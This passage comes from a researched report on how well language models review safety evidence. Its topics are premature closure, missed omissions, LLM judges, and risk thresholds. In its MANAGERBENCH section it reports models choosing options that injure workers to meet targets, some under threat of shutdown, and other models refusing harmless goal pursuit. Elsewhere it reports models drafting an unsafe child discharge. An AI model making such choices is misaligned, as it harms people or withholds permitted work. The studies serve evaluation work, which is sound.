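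The simpler reward had a drawback too, because the model made more correct decisions but depended less on the evidence behind them. Removing the grounds had lowered the fine-tuned model's closure rate by 26 points relative to the control, but after reinforcement learning it lowered the rate by only 16. The model's skill may not transfer to other fields, either. No model was clearly better than chance within any single new field, such as pipeline accidents or medical records. Gemini left open only four of the twelve medical records that lacked the finding that would confirm the diagnosis. A company that wanted a model to review device dossiers would probably have to train it on them and then test it with evidence removed.

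### Premature closure in medicine

In medicine, *premature closure* means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) looked for it in DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, all older than the two large models in Nautil. They removed the correct option from 250 multiple-choice questions based on US licensing exams and told the models they could abstain. The models picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A second set of questions, from African medical schools, gave almost the same range.

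These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because an exam question implies that one of the options is right. The study's 861 realistic health conversations are more informative. In 181 of them, physicians judged that a safe answer needed more context but saw no sign of danger. The models answered without asking for that context 73% to 96% of the time. In another 180, context was also missing but the symptoms might have been urgent, and the failure rate was 5% to 36%.

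Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit danger but tend to overlook missing information when a case looks harmless. However, the two kinds of case had different standards. A model failed a harmless-looking case if it answered without seeking clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would meet the second standard without noticing that anything was missing. The comparison therefore shows that models recognise alarming symptoms, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can judge how complete the information is.

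This is still a problem when a model judges a safety dossier that reads well. A thousand days without incident and nine passed alarm tests contain no danger sign, and the untested tenth fault seems more like the missing context in the harmless cases than like chest pain.

Telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident helped only partly. They picked a wrong option on about 48% of the unanswerable questions, down from 70%. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on the answerable questions. In the realistic conversations, a similar instruction reduced premature closure by four to eight points.

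One of the study's adversarial questions resembles a release decision. It describes a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asks for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Four of the five models complied, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. But the user had already chosen the plan, so those four may have been deferring to the user rather than misjudging the evidence.

### Reviewing a safety case

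Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims to establish. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and circles contain "solutions", the notation's word for evidence. Other symbols show context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has yet supported. For the insulin controller, one goal might be that the alarm catches every listed fault. The strategy would be to argue fault by fault, with ten smaller goals underneath. Nine of these would end in a circle citing a test, but the tenth, for sensor drift, would have no circle.

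Drawing the argument this way makes that gap easy to see, though it does not show whether the nine tests were realistic.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases, converted from diagrams into structured text. One of the cases covered a painkiller pump that patients control themselves. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard:

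- whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence
- whether the structure is sound, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims
- whether the case is complete and unambiguous in what it expresses
- whether the premises, taken together, are convincing enough to support the conclusion, and what might defeat it

Only the last asks directly whether the evidence is sufficient, and the standard treats it as the hardest of the four.

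The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed and inadequate for certification). Their average ratings all fell near the middle of the scale, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed little on individual ratings. Yu and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine. The measure is harsh here because it counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement. Even so, one model's rating would be a poor way to tell a strong safety case from a weak one.

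GPT-4.1's average rating was also 0.55 to 0.75 points harsher on every criterion when the prompt took it step by step through finding, describing and fixing problems. A shift of that size could reverse the verdict on a safety case near the pass mark, even if the case had not changed.

The written comments were more useful than the ratings. A human assessor found most of the reviews produced with the step-by-step prompts highly informative. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case claimed "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" without offering any evidence. Missing evidence like this is easier to catch than a test that proves too little. The models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, and they missed some duplicated labels even when told to list them all. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the true flaws in each case, so they could not measure what share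 of them the models found.

### Finding defeaters

A more modest use is to have a model suggest defeaters and let people decide which ones matter. Graydon and Lehman (2025), the two NASA researchers whose doubts Guerra and Khlaaf cite, were unconvinced by the early studies of this idea. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on language models and safety arguments, only eight of which tested whether the method worked.

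Some tests covered the notation, with questions such as how many elements a diagram can contain. A model can learn those answers from online manuals. Other tests measured whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One team asked a model for defeaters to 58 claims in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and reported that the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had written. The human-written examples had appeared in papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered them. They were also small academic examples that lacked much of what real certification requires.

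Graydon and Lehman also ask what baseline the models should be compared against. If the models learn common patterns of defeater from past cases, engineers could use the same patterns as a checklist. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides a basis for one. The taxonomy is drawn from six safety arguments and has seven broad categories. Its entries include omitting key evidence, testing under the wrong conditions, and arguing from ignorance, as when someone concludes that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Reading too much into 1,000 clean days is also an argument from ignorance. A fair trial would give one group of engineers the checklist and another group the model, and compare the real defeaters that each group found.

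Even grading a suggested defeater is hard. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for an adaptive cruise control and for the collider's protection system. Two experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay in the argument, and why it mattered. On the "why" scores for the cruise control, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly top marks, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any score was 0.44.

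Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. Its F1 score averaged 0.84, where 1 means it matched the expert labels perfectly. The program may save time by filtering out vague suggestions. But it predicts only how experts would grade a defeater's wording and relevance, and a specific, well-explained defeater can still concern a trivial hazard. The grades also cover only the defeaters that the model raised, and it may have missed the one that matters most to a deployment decision.

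A suggestion also does no good if the developers dismiss it and nobody can later find out why. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater that states who raised it, why it was accepted or rejected, and what risk remains after any fix. The researchers based the format on 46 papers and tried it on two systems. If a model raised sensor drift and the controller's developers ruled it out, an auditor could use the record to check their reasoning.

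### Estimating the wrong risk

Plentiful, accurate evidence can still measure the wrong quantity. Suppose the developers of the insulin controller used hospital records to estimate the danger of low blood sugar at night. Nurses would have treated many patients before they came to harm, so the records would understate the danger to someone asleep at home, no matter how many the developers collected.

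*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would notice this type of problem when asked to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers deciding which reports to investigate need to know how much danger a child would face without an investigation. But the records include children who were investigated and received services, which may have made them safer. The code should estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, given what the workers know about the child (X). Code that learns from all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected recorded outcome, and can make the children who benefited most from help look as if they never needed it.

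One remedy is to train only on the cases that received no intervention. Without a hint, the six older models used this or an equivalent method in 20% of employment responses and never in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 78% of responses in employment, 23% in child welfare and 2% in healthcare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment task was easier because its dataset is famous in research on this problem.

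The results were very different when the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions. The newer models answered correctly in 448 of 450 responses, even though the prompt still did not state the target. The older models did so a little over half the time. The newer models could evidently apply the method but needed a description of how the predictions would be used.

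Without the description, the newer models often noticed the problem but left it in the code. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses, they explained that past interventions had affected the outcomes, but their code did not correct for this. In 63 of those 86, they also warned that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. These responses are honest, and using the recorded outcome was a defensible reading of the request because the prompt did not specify what to predict. The danger is that someone could run the code without reading the warning.

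Writing a prediction program differs from judging a finished one, and nobody asked these models whether the system was ready for use. A reviewer may see the flaw more easily in someone else's code. But if the finding also applies to reviewing, a user should tell the model where the system will operate and what decisions it will inform, as a safety case must do anyway. For the insulin controller, the user would say that patients will use it at home while asleep, with nobody staffing the emergency line.

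The description of use may not elicit everything a reviewer needs. Training on untreated cases gives the right answer only if, among people with the same recorded facts, the choice of whom to help was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. That assumption would fail if hotline workers acted on worries they never wrote down. When Zhang and Coston explicitly told the newer models to use this method, all of them did, but only 21% of their responses named any assumption behind it.

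## Why do models miss absent tests and safeguards?

When Bi and colleagues removed the decisive evidence from accident files, Gemini 3.8 Flash still closed nearly every case. One explanation is that models notice what a file contains much more readily than what it lacks. If the insulin controller's dossier claims that the alarm passed its low-battery test, a reviewer can check that claim against the test report. If a drift test is missing, she has no claim to check, so she has to work out that the test should exist, search for it, and draw a conclusion from finding nothing.

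### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in about the simplest setting possible. They deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both versions, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, rises when a model lists missing lines and falls when it lists lines that are still there.

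A short program that compares the two versions would find every deletion and score 100. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71, and no model scored above 40 on the pull requests. When three models were instead asked to find lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and pull requests, they found nearly all of the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86 on the pull requests. They averaged about 57 points lower on deletions from the same kinds of document.

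That comparison is a little unfair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a block of code even without the original beside it. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the insertions harder to spot with invented lines that suited each document, such as legal clauses in contracts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still found insertions more easily than deletions.

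Newer models score almost perfectly on part of the original test. In *AbsenceBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 on poems. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the benchmark with the later Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 99 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on pull requests, depending on the prompt. The more recent GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 may do better. A model that can run code could also compare the files with a program.

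Damaged text makes omissions harder for models to find. When Tong and colleagues inserted random spaces inside words, as a poor scan might, the three models generally found fewer deletions. Moderate damage usually lowered detection more than putting a space between every letter. Safety dossiers often include scanned reports, so a reviewer should check that the text is clean before asking a model what is missing.

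### Why a gap is hard to find

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer, the design behind most language models, draws on earlier text. For each word it writes, the model computes a "query", a list of numbers that represents what would be useful at that point. It compares the query with a "key" for each piece of earlier text and draws most heavily on the pieces whose keys match best. When a line has been deleted from a document, the original contains a key for that line but the shortened version does not. The model can find the line in the original, but it must then detect that nothing in the shortened version matches it. In the standard design, attention weights always add up to one, so the model still draws on some text when there is no good match, perhaps a similar line nearby.

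To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 36 to 65, and the other two models improved as well. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where to look, and nobody examined the attention inside the models. Markers also aren't a practical remedy for a safety review, because anyone who could place them correctly would already know about the gaps.

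### Omissions in clinical notes

A reviewer of a safety dossier has no complete original to compare it with. Checking medical notes comes closer to this situation. Hospitals and clinics use AI scribes to turn recorded consultations into draft notes, and in three published audits omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Companies often check the notes with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice the omissions.

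They built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs they had removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in the other 202 they had added or altered something. The judge read the transcript of the consultation and one note at a time. Eight judge designs combined three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note leaves out nothing important
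- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score out of ten
- whether to ask once, or eight times and combine the answers

The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the same note without the error, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their poor results are unsurprising, but the four that included one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

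In practice, a judge sees one note, without a clean version to compare it with. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be noise. Two yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

These figures come from one GPT-family model, which had to answer without extended reasoning. With a Gemini model, two of the designs scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on added or altered content. One of these designs caught about a fifth of the flawed notes with few false alarms. So how badly a judge does on a single note depends on the model, but both models were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content.

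### Remedies that helped little

Fox and colleagues first tried explicitly instructing a judge already in commercial use to report omissions. The share of flawed notes it caught rose from 13% to 26%, but false alarms stayed at 12%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped slightly. Repetition can cancel out random mistakes, but it does little about an omission that the judge misses every time.

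They also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes it led to. One rewritten prompt improved discrimination by five points on the consultations used to select it, but did two points worse than the original on new ones. A company that tested such a prompt only on the first set of consultations would have adopted it for no benefit.

More reasoning helped with some prompts. It raised a plain judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but the judge also got better at spotting added and altered content, so the gap between omissions and these other changes did not close.

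### Giving the judge something to look for

A different procedure worked better. One model call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades how serious omitting each fact would be. The judge then checks whether each fact is present, partly present or absent in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. Each flag included the missing fact.

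GEPA's best early prompt had used much the same idea, telling the judge to list the facts and check them one by one, but the test settings did not allow this. When the researchers allowed extended reasoning, the judge using that prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This cost about five cents a note instead of 45, but the judge returned only a score, so someone still had to find what was missing.

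The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a plain judge the list but still asked for one overall score, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, discrimination reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts would lose much of the gain, because a note has about 38 facts and one absence barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, with false alarms at 2.1% for both methods, averaging caught 7.6% of the flawed notes and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

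The test behind this result favors methods that list facts from transcripts, because the researchers built it by doing the same. They respond that a separate fact-checking method, with its own prompts, did about as well on the same pairs. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the fact-listing system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which had given which verdict. The physician sided with the fact-listing system every time, but ten cases is a small sample and the physician co-wrote the study.

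The false-alarm rates did not hold for real notes from commercial scribes. The two methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that an earlier audit had cleared, although some of those flags may have been correct. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32% of the notes with known omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Even at its best, the method is more informative when it flags a note than when it doesn't. Suppose 30 of 100 notes lack something important. In the test, the single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of good notes. At those rates, it would flag about 11 of the 30 and 4 of the other 70, so most flags would be right. But 19 of the 85 unflagged notes would also have an omission, which is 22%, not far below the original 30%. If a safety reviewer worked at these rates, its objections would be worth investigating, but a lack of objections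 would be a poor reason to approve a system.

### Human reviewers

Humans also miss omissions, though perhaps for a different reason. Fox and colleagues did not test people themselves, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. In other published studies, people caught up to 92% of planted errors, depending on the task and whether they had the source document.

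The tasks differ too much for a ranking. Still, the physicians' results suggest that omissions are not necessarily harder to catch than other errors. They also suggest that a person who reads through a dossier after the model may miss the same gap, so the human reviewer probably needs a list too.

### When "none found" means "none"

Suppose a reviewer has searched properly and found no record of a failure. She still has to decide what that shows. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain flaw, and let s be the probability that the search would find the flaw if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the flaw is

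p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw, and a search that would detect the flaw 95% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the search could never have detected the flaw, as when a simulator doesn't model sensor drift, the chance stays at 10%. Finding no failures is therefore evidence that none exist only to the extent that the search would have found them.

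In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing mention shows that something is absent. The questions in their benchmark, CROWN-QA, are about whether something appears in a record, and the text shown never mentions it. One example is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase isn't in the titles shown, the right answer is "no" when they are presented as the official index of all titles, but "unknown" when the same titles are presented as the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is also "unknown" if the index is complete but covers only the main track, because the question is about the whole conference. A "no" is justified only if the record is complete for its own scope and that scope includes everything the question covers.

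The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in what the record covers. Min and colleagues count two kinds of error. The *over-closure rate* is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answers "no", and the *under-closure rate* is the share of "no" cases in which it answers "unknown". If the question is whether a device has a dangerous fault, over-closure makes false approval more likely, and under-closure makes it more likely that approval is wrongly withheld.

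The table compares a plain prompt with one that states the rule and asks the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Over-closure, plain | Under-closure, plain | Over-closure, rule and reasoning | Under-closure, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 28% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

With the plain prompt, all three models were more likely to close a question too early (over-closure) than to leave it open needlessly (under-closure). The better prompt reduced over-closure in all three models and under-closure in Qwen and Haiku, though Gemma's under-closure rose slightly. When the text stated outright whether a list was complete or partial, the models with the better prompt got both versions right in at least 95% of pairs. They did far worse when only the type of source implied it. Across the four main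 prompts, the models answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete records but only 0% to 28% of the implicitly partial ones. The high scores on complete records don't by themselves show that the models recognised completeness, because a model that treated every record as complete would score 100% on them.

Other prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Qwen had to check its own answer, over-closure fell to 9% but under-closure rose to 42%. Min and colleagues also asked the models to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence covered everything the question did. When the models answered wrongly, their first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered.

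Results on real documents were uneven. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models always answered "unknown" when they saw only one subsection of a drug label's warnings. When they saw an incomplete selection of titles from conference proceedings, Qwen answered "unknown" in 67% of cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%. All three models are small, and larger ones may do better.

The controller's record of 1,000 clean simulated days is also implicitly partial. The word "simulated" is the only sign that some faults may never have had a chance to occur. The models did much better when the text stated what had been covered, so developers could prevent some of these errors by writing "the simulation did not include sensor drift" beside the result.

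### The insulin dossier, reviewed twice

Suppose the controller's dossier lists ten faults in one chapter and has nine test reports in another. A user asks a model, "Is anything missing?" The model can confirm that each report supports its claim. But the test chapter never mentions drift, so the model will find the gap only if it compares the reports with the list of faults. A good model may well do that. It may also answer that the dossier is complete, or suggest additions that would suit almost any medical device, such as longer follow-up. A busy reader could mistake those suggestions for the result of a thorough search.

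The second time, the user gives the model the ten faults and asks it to fill in a row for each, quoting the test result and marking the test present, partial or absent. Nine rows are easy to fill. For the tenth, the model has no result to quote, so the correct entry is "absent". The user has also specified beforehand that any listed fault without a passed test blocks approval.

Each row should require a result, since a document can exist without containing one. A file called "Alarm test 10: sensor drift" might hold only a plan for the test. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) defines the "container fallacy" as treating the existence of a record as proof that it contains enough. In 64 synthetic cases about the decisions of AI agents, three simple rules that accepted a record because it existed produced claims that were too strong in 50% to 75% of cases. Solozobov tested fixed rules rather than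 language models, but a model with a badly worded checklist would follow much the same rule.

A checklist can also fail if the dossier mentions the missing item somewhere else. In 57 notes, Fox and colleagues removed a fact from its main place but left a restatement elsewhere. The fact-listing system flagged none, and the single prompt flagged four. This may be tolerable in a medical note, since a careful reader can still find the fact. In the dossier, the equivalent might be a summary claiming that the alarm "detects all ten faults, including sensor drift". If the model accepts that sentence as evidence, it will mark the tenth row as present. The user should therefore tell the model to take results only from the test reports.

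Even a complete checklist of alarm faults would miss that the emergency line closes at night, because that isn't an alarm fault. The user also needs a list of the other safeguards, with the hours and places in which each one works. To catch the danger of drift while the line is closed, someone has to combine the two lists and check what protects the patient from each fault at each time of day.

### Hazards nobody listed

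Suppose two diabetic sisters share a bedroom, and one sister's controller connects to the other's sensor and sets her dose from her sister's glucose level. If the developers never thought of this fault, it is not among the ten listed, and the model could fill in every row correctly without coming across it. Passing all ten tests shows that the alarm catches those ten faults, but it would show that the alarm catches every dangerous fault only if the list were complete. The models in CROWN-QA often took that kind of completeness for granted.

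If the model writes the list itself, it may leave items out at that stage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are better at judging single items than at producing complete lists. In one test, a model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 (1 is perfect), while scores for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Having another model review the list may not help much, because the models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

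Those models answered without extended reasoning, which can solve the problem when a short rule defines the list. Extended reasoning almost closed the gap between judging and listing for GPT-5.1. Results were mixed when models had to write tests for computer programs from a description, where no short rule defines every correct program. A capable model with time to reason should be able to apply a short rule such as "every fault on the developers' list", but no short rule defines every way this controller could hurt someone.

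The consequences of an incomplete list also depend on its use. In the programming task, the models' tests mostly rejected correct programs because they checked for requirements nobody had specified, which is closer to false withholding. A hazard list with a missing entry instead makes approval easier, because the reviewer never asks about that hazard.

A user can reduce the danger by drawing up the list of hazards before showing the model the dossier, much as Fox and colleagues' system lists the facts before reading the note. This keeps the developers' choice of tests from deciding what counts as a hazard. Good sources include reports of accidents with similar devices, as well as nurses and patients, who know about shared bedrooms. None of them can guarantee a complete list, so the model's verdict should name the list it used. If the verdict is "all ten listed faults have a passed test",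 others can check it and add to the list. They may stop looking if it is only "nothing is missing".

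## Do models approve systems whose dangers they recognise?

A model can notice that the insulin controller's dossier lacks a drift test and still approve the controller, either because it underestimates the danger or because its threshold for rejecting a system is too high. Distinguishing between these explanations requires asking the model for its risk estimate and its verdict separately.

### Estimates and verdicts in emergency triage

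Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this for emergency triage, which means deciding whether a patient needs to go to hospital at once. In an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had sent only 48% of the emergency patients to hospital, and about 10% of the others. The obvious explanation was that the model behind the service knew too little medicine.

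To check this, Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions, and asked for a recommendation in a separate conversation. Comparing the two sets of answers gives a model's threshold for sending a patient to hospital. If a model does so whenever it puts the probability of an emergency above about 9%, or one in eleven, it behaves as though missing an emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The threshold formula is the same as before, with sending a patient to hospital in place of withholding approval.

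Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models estimated a higher probability for the emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Their recommendations varied much more. When nobody stated any priorities, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients to hospital unnecessarily.

Whether ChatGPT Health did worse than these models depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary hospital visit. The main set had 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, so ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and sent about 51 people to hospital needlessly. A model at the bad end of both ranges would miss about four emergencies and send about 143 people needlessly. That model would still have the better record if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

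Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as making an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold alone should have produced some extra unnecessary referrals, so the original answers were probably inconsistent as well as too lenient. The researchers suspect the same of the service, because it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own estimates would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. They could not test this directly because that version of the service is no longer available and its instructions were never public.

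The other models also shifted their verdicts in the instructed direction, but not always far enough. GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely, as did the DeepSeek models when they could reason. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted less than instructed, especially at extreme cost ratios such as 100 to 1. A 1% decision threshold implies almost exactly that ratio, so a user who gives it to a model should check that the model's verdicts change.

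Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. A model can rank ten dossiers correctly from safest to most dangerous and still give every one too low a probability of failure. If it were told to withhold approval when that probability is above 1%, it would then approve dangerous systems. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from past cases with known answers, which corrects for a consistent error. A hospital could collect enough triage cases to do this, but a nuclear regulator could not, because it has few past reactor approvals to learn from and very few that ended badly.

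The study is convincing on its main point, that a model's verdicts can be poor even when its estimates are good, but the exact percentages are less certain. Each case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 clear emergencies may amount to only four different medical scenarios. On a larger set with 640 emergencies, including many borderline cases, the models with high reasoning still ranked the patients correctly 88% to 94% of the time.

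### Does a model's risk attitude carry over?

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tolerance for risk in one task predicts its tolerance in others. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through unpredictable wind, assigned patients an urgency level, and divided money among investments. In each task, the participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). The researchers then fitted a curve that gave the expected decision at each level of perceived danger, and used its average height as the measure of risk attitude. If two participants both rate the wind at 70, the one who flies straight on gets the higher score.

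Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception. It was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in triage and investing. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with six models. The drone task also measured danger differently. Participants rated it after the flight, when a bad flight could have made the conditions seem worse. A model's sensitivity to rising danger in one task did not predict its sensitivity in another.

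This is some reason to expect that a model with a low threshold for approving investments will also have a low one for medical devices. But one exception in six is too many for a safety reviewer, so a company should measure the model's threshold on the kind of dossier the model will review.

The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered near the middle. Sun and colleagues attribute the clustering to training that averages over many people's preferences. Six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But if the clustering is real, a panel of models would contain fewer unusually cautious reviewers than a panel of people.

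### Choosing the goal over people's safety

In triage, the models had no incentive to favour a particular answer. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models one by putting them in charge of an organisation with a target to meet. In one scenario, a model managing a farm must maximise crop yield. It can choose an option that meets the target but causes minor injuries among the workers, or one that protects the workers but misses the target. The scenarios add pressure with statements that the harm is statistically small and hard to trace, that competitors already accept it, or that the model may be shut down if it fails.

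A model that always chose the cautious option would look perfectly safe on these scenarios. The researchers therefore wrote a control set in which meeting the target would damage only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should pursue it. The main test had 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 controls. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, a and b, calculated as 2ab / (a + b). It is zero for a model that always chooses caution or always chooses the target.

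| Model | Avoided harm to people | Pursued the target when only objects were at risk | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |

Simhi and colleagues tested whether models recognised the harm to people by asking them which option was more harmful. On their scale, 1 meant that the option that met the target was much worse and 4 meant that neither was worse. For the scenarios with harm to people, human raters averaged 2.1, and the models' averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. Both human raters and models rated the control scenarios closer to neutral. Qwen-3-8B gave the harmful options the most severe average rating of any model, 1.1, but chose them in about 93% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest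 average rating, 3.0, and almost never chose them.

These models could tell which option was worse and often chose it anyway. But the rating question was only comparative, and a model can know that injuring workers is worse than missing a target and still underestimate how much worse. Some of what the researchers call "flawed prioritization" could therefore come from misjudging the size of the harm. Unlike the triage researchers, they did not ask the models separately how likely an outcome was and how bad it would be.

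The models made much worse choices when the prompt said that the goal had to be achieved and that nothing else mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro then avoided harm to people in under 1% of cases, while GPT-5 with high reasoning still did so in 76% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 90%. This is partly obedience, because a user who writes such a prompt has asked the model to put the goal first. The result is a reason to keep the launch target out of a model's instructions when it reviews a deployment.

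The scenarios also offered only two options, and the researchers counted a refusal to choose as a failure, whereas a safety reviewer can withhold approval and ask for more evidence. The models had a stake in the operation they were deciding how to run, while a reviewer normally has none.

### A decision to deploy

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) directly tested how GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older o3 make deployment decisions. The model plays a professional responsible for an AI system, such as a clinical director overseeing an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delay or cancellation earns nothing. The model first decides whether to inspect a safety report. If it does, it learns of a problem and must halt the launch, proceed, or proceed after a partial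 mitigation.

In the threshold formula, D is 100 and H is 150, so launching has the higher expected score whenever the probability of failure is below 40%. This is a very lenient standard for a medical system. The models still usually halted the launch when the report described a serious problem, such as reduced accuracy in 15% of cases or an error rate 34% higher for a protected group. The halt rate in these cases was 88% for o3, 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for both Claude models. When the report described only a documentation error, the models usually proceeded.

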